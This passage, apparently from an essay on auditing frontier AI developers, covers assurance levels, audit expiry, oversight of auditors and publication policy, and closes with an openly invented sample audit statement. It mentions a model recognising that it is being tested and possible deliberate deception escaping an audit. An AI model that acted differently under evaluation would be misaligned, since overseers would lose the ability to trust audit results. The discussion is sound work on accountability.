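| 4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They regard levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. In January they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Completeness is the hardest part, because an auditor who examines everything the company provides may still miss a model that someone carried out of the building on a USB stick. They therefore suggest combining technical checks, such as an account of how the company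 used its computing power, with rewards for whistleblowers.

A single level can hide differences between parts of an audit. METR's access to Anthropic's staff and internal data resembled level 2, but it had no direct access to the unreleased models, which is closer to level 1. An audit report should therefore state the level and describe the auditor's access.

Under the proposal, each conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases as they happen, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The threshold needs to be high enough that small updates don't cancel the certificate,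 but low enough that a certificate doesn't stay valid after the system has changed substantially.

The board and some regulators would get the full report. The auditor would confirm that the public summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as Gujarat's back-checkers did. To prevent capture, its board would need many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

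### How much to publish

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Even a long company report does not show that its figures are right.

The case for fuller publication is that a confidential audit only shifts the need for trust from the developer to the auditor. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), including Brundage, accept in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. Publication lets people chosen by neither the developer nor the auditor look for mistakes. For example, researchers exposed the weak leaderboard claims by re-examining public results.

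Brundage and colleagues are right that publication isn't enough, and they also think developers should share more than they do. Developers should therefore add auditors without publishing less. Colorado publishes most of its audit and withholds only what could identify a voter. An AI developer has more to protect, but it could safely reveal the test plan, the number of versions tested, the number of failures, and what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Full publication should be the default, and the developer should have to justify each redaction.

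### Gamed tests, hidden failures and misread grades

Publishing more about a test makes it easier to game, because developers can tune a model to questions they can predict. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret until the auditor has used them, but not to hide the test plan or the results. Fresh questions don't help if the model can detect a test by its style, so auditors also need records of the model's real use.

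Secrecy can also hide failure, as it did with iVote's failed checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. A regulator with the full report could also check that the public summary leaves out nothing important. These measures won't satisfy someone who distrusts the developer, the auditor and the regulator. For that person, the best option is probably to let critics nominate observers.

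The audit levels may mislead people because they describe how thoroughly an auditor checked, not how safe a company is. A level 3 audit could find terrible safeguards, yet a customer could easily read "level 3 of 4" as a good grade. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud. Simple labels raised trust substantially in experiments, so an explanation deep in a report is unlikely to prevent this mistake. The finding and its limits should appear on the same page, although none of those experiments tested whether customers would read both.

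### A sample audit statement

Pellworth AI, its model and its auditor are invented.

| Pellworth 3 | Audit statement, 12 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | When someone asks once for help with a cyberattack, Pellworth 3 gives usable help less than 1% of the time. The claim covers requests like the 10,000 in the auditor's pool. |
| Finding | The evidence supports the claim. The model gave usable help with 1 of 500 requests, and the plan allowed no more than 1. A model that helped with 1% of the pool would have had about a 4% chance of passing. |
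| Depth of the check | Level 1 of 4, limited assurance. The level describes how much the auditor checked, not how safe Pellworth is. |
| Auditor | Harrow Street Audit. A public body chose the firm at random from a qualified pool and paid it a flat fee from an industry levy. |
| Order of events | The auditor registered the plan and the pool on 1 February. Pellworth registered the model, its standing instructions and its filters on 8 February. Members of the public rolled dice to choose the 500 requests on 11 February. |
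| Access | The auditor ran the registered version in secure hardware at a cloud company with no stake in Pellworth, read the safety policy and interviewed four employees. Pellworth refused to show its 2026 incident log and gave no good reason, which the auditor treats as grounds for doubt. |
| Taken on trust | Customers receive the registered version, and Pellworth follows its written policy. |
| Disagreements | Two graders, one of whom a consumer group critical of Pellworth had nominated, agreed that 497 answers were safe. A third grader judged one of the other three to be usable help. If all three had counted, the claim would have failed. |
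| Redactions | Pellworth removed the settings of its filters. The auditor removed the text of 40 requests that could help attackers. The regulator has both, and the auditor confirms that neither changes the finding. |
| Other audits | Pellworth began an audit of an earlier version in November 2026 and stopped it before it finished. |
| Remaining doubt | People who repeat or reword a request many times may succeed far more often. The model may have recognised the test. The audit did not cover biological weapons, theft of the model or Pellworth's unreleased systems, and it was not designed to expose deliberate deception. |
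| Expiry | 12 June 2027, or earlier if Pellworth changes the model, its instructions, filters or tools, or has a serious incident. |
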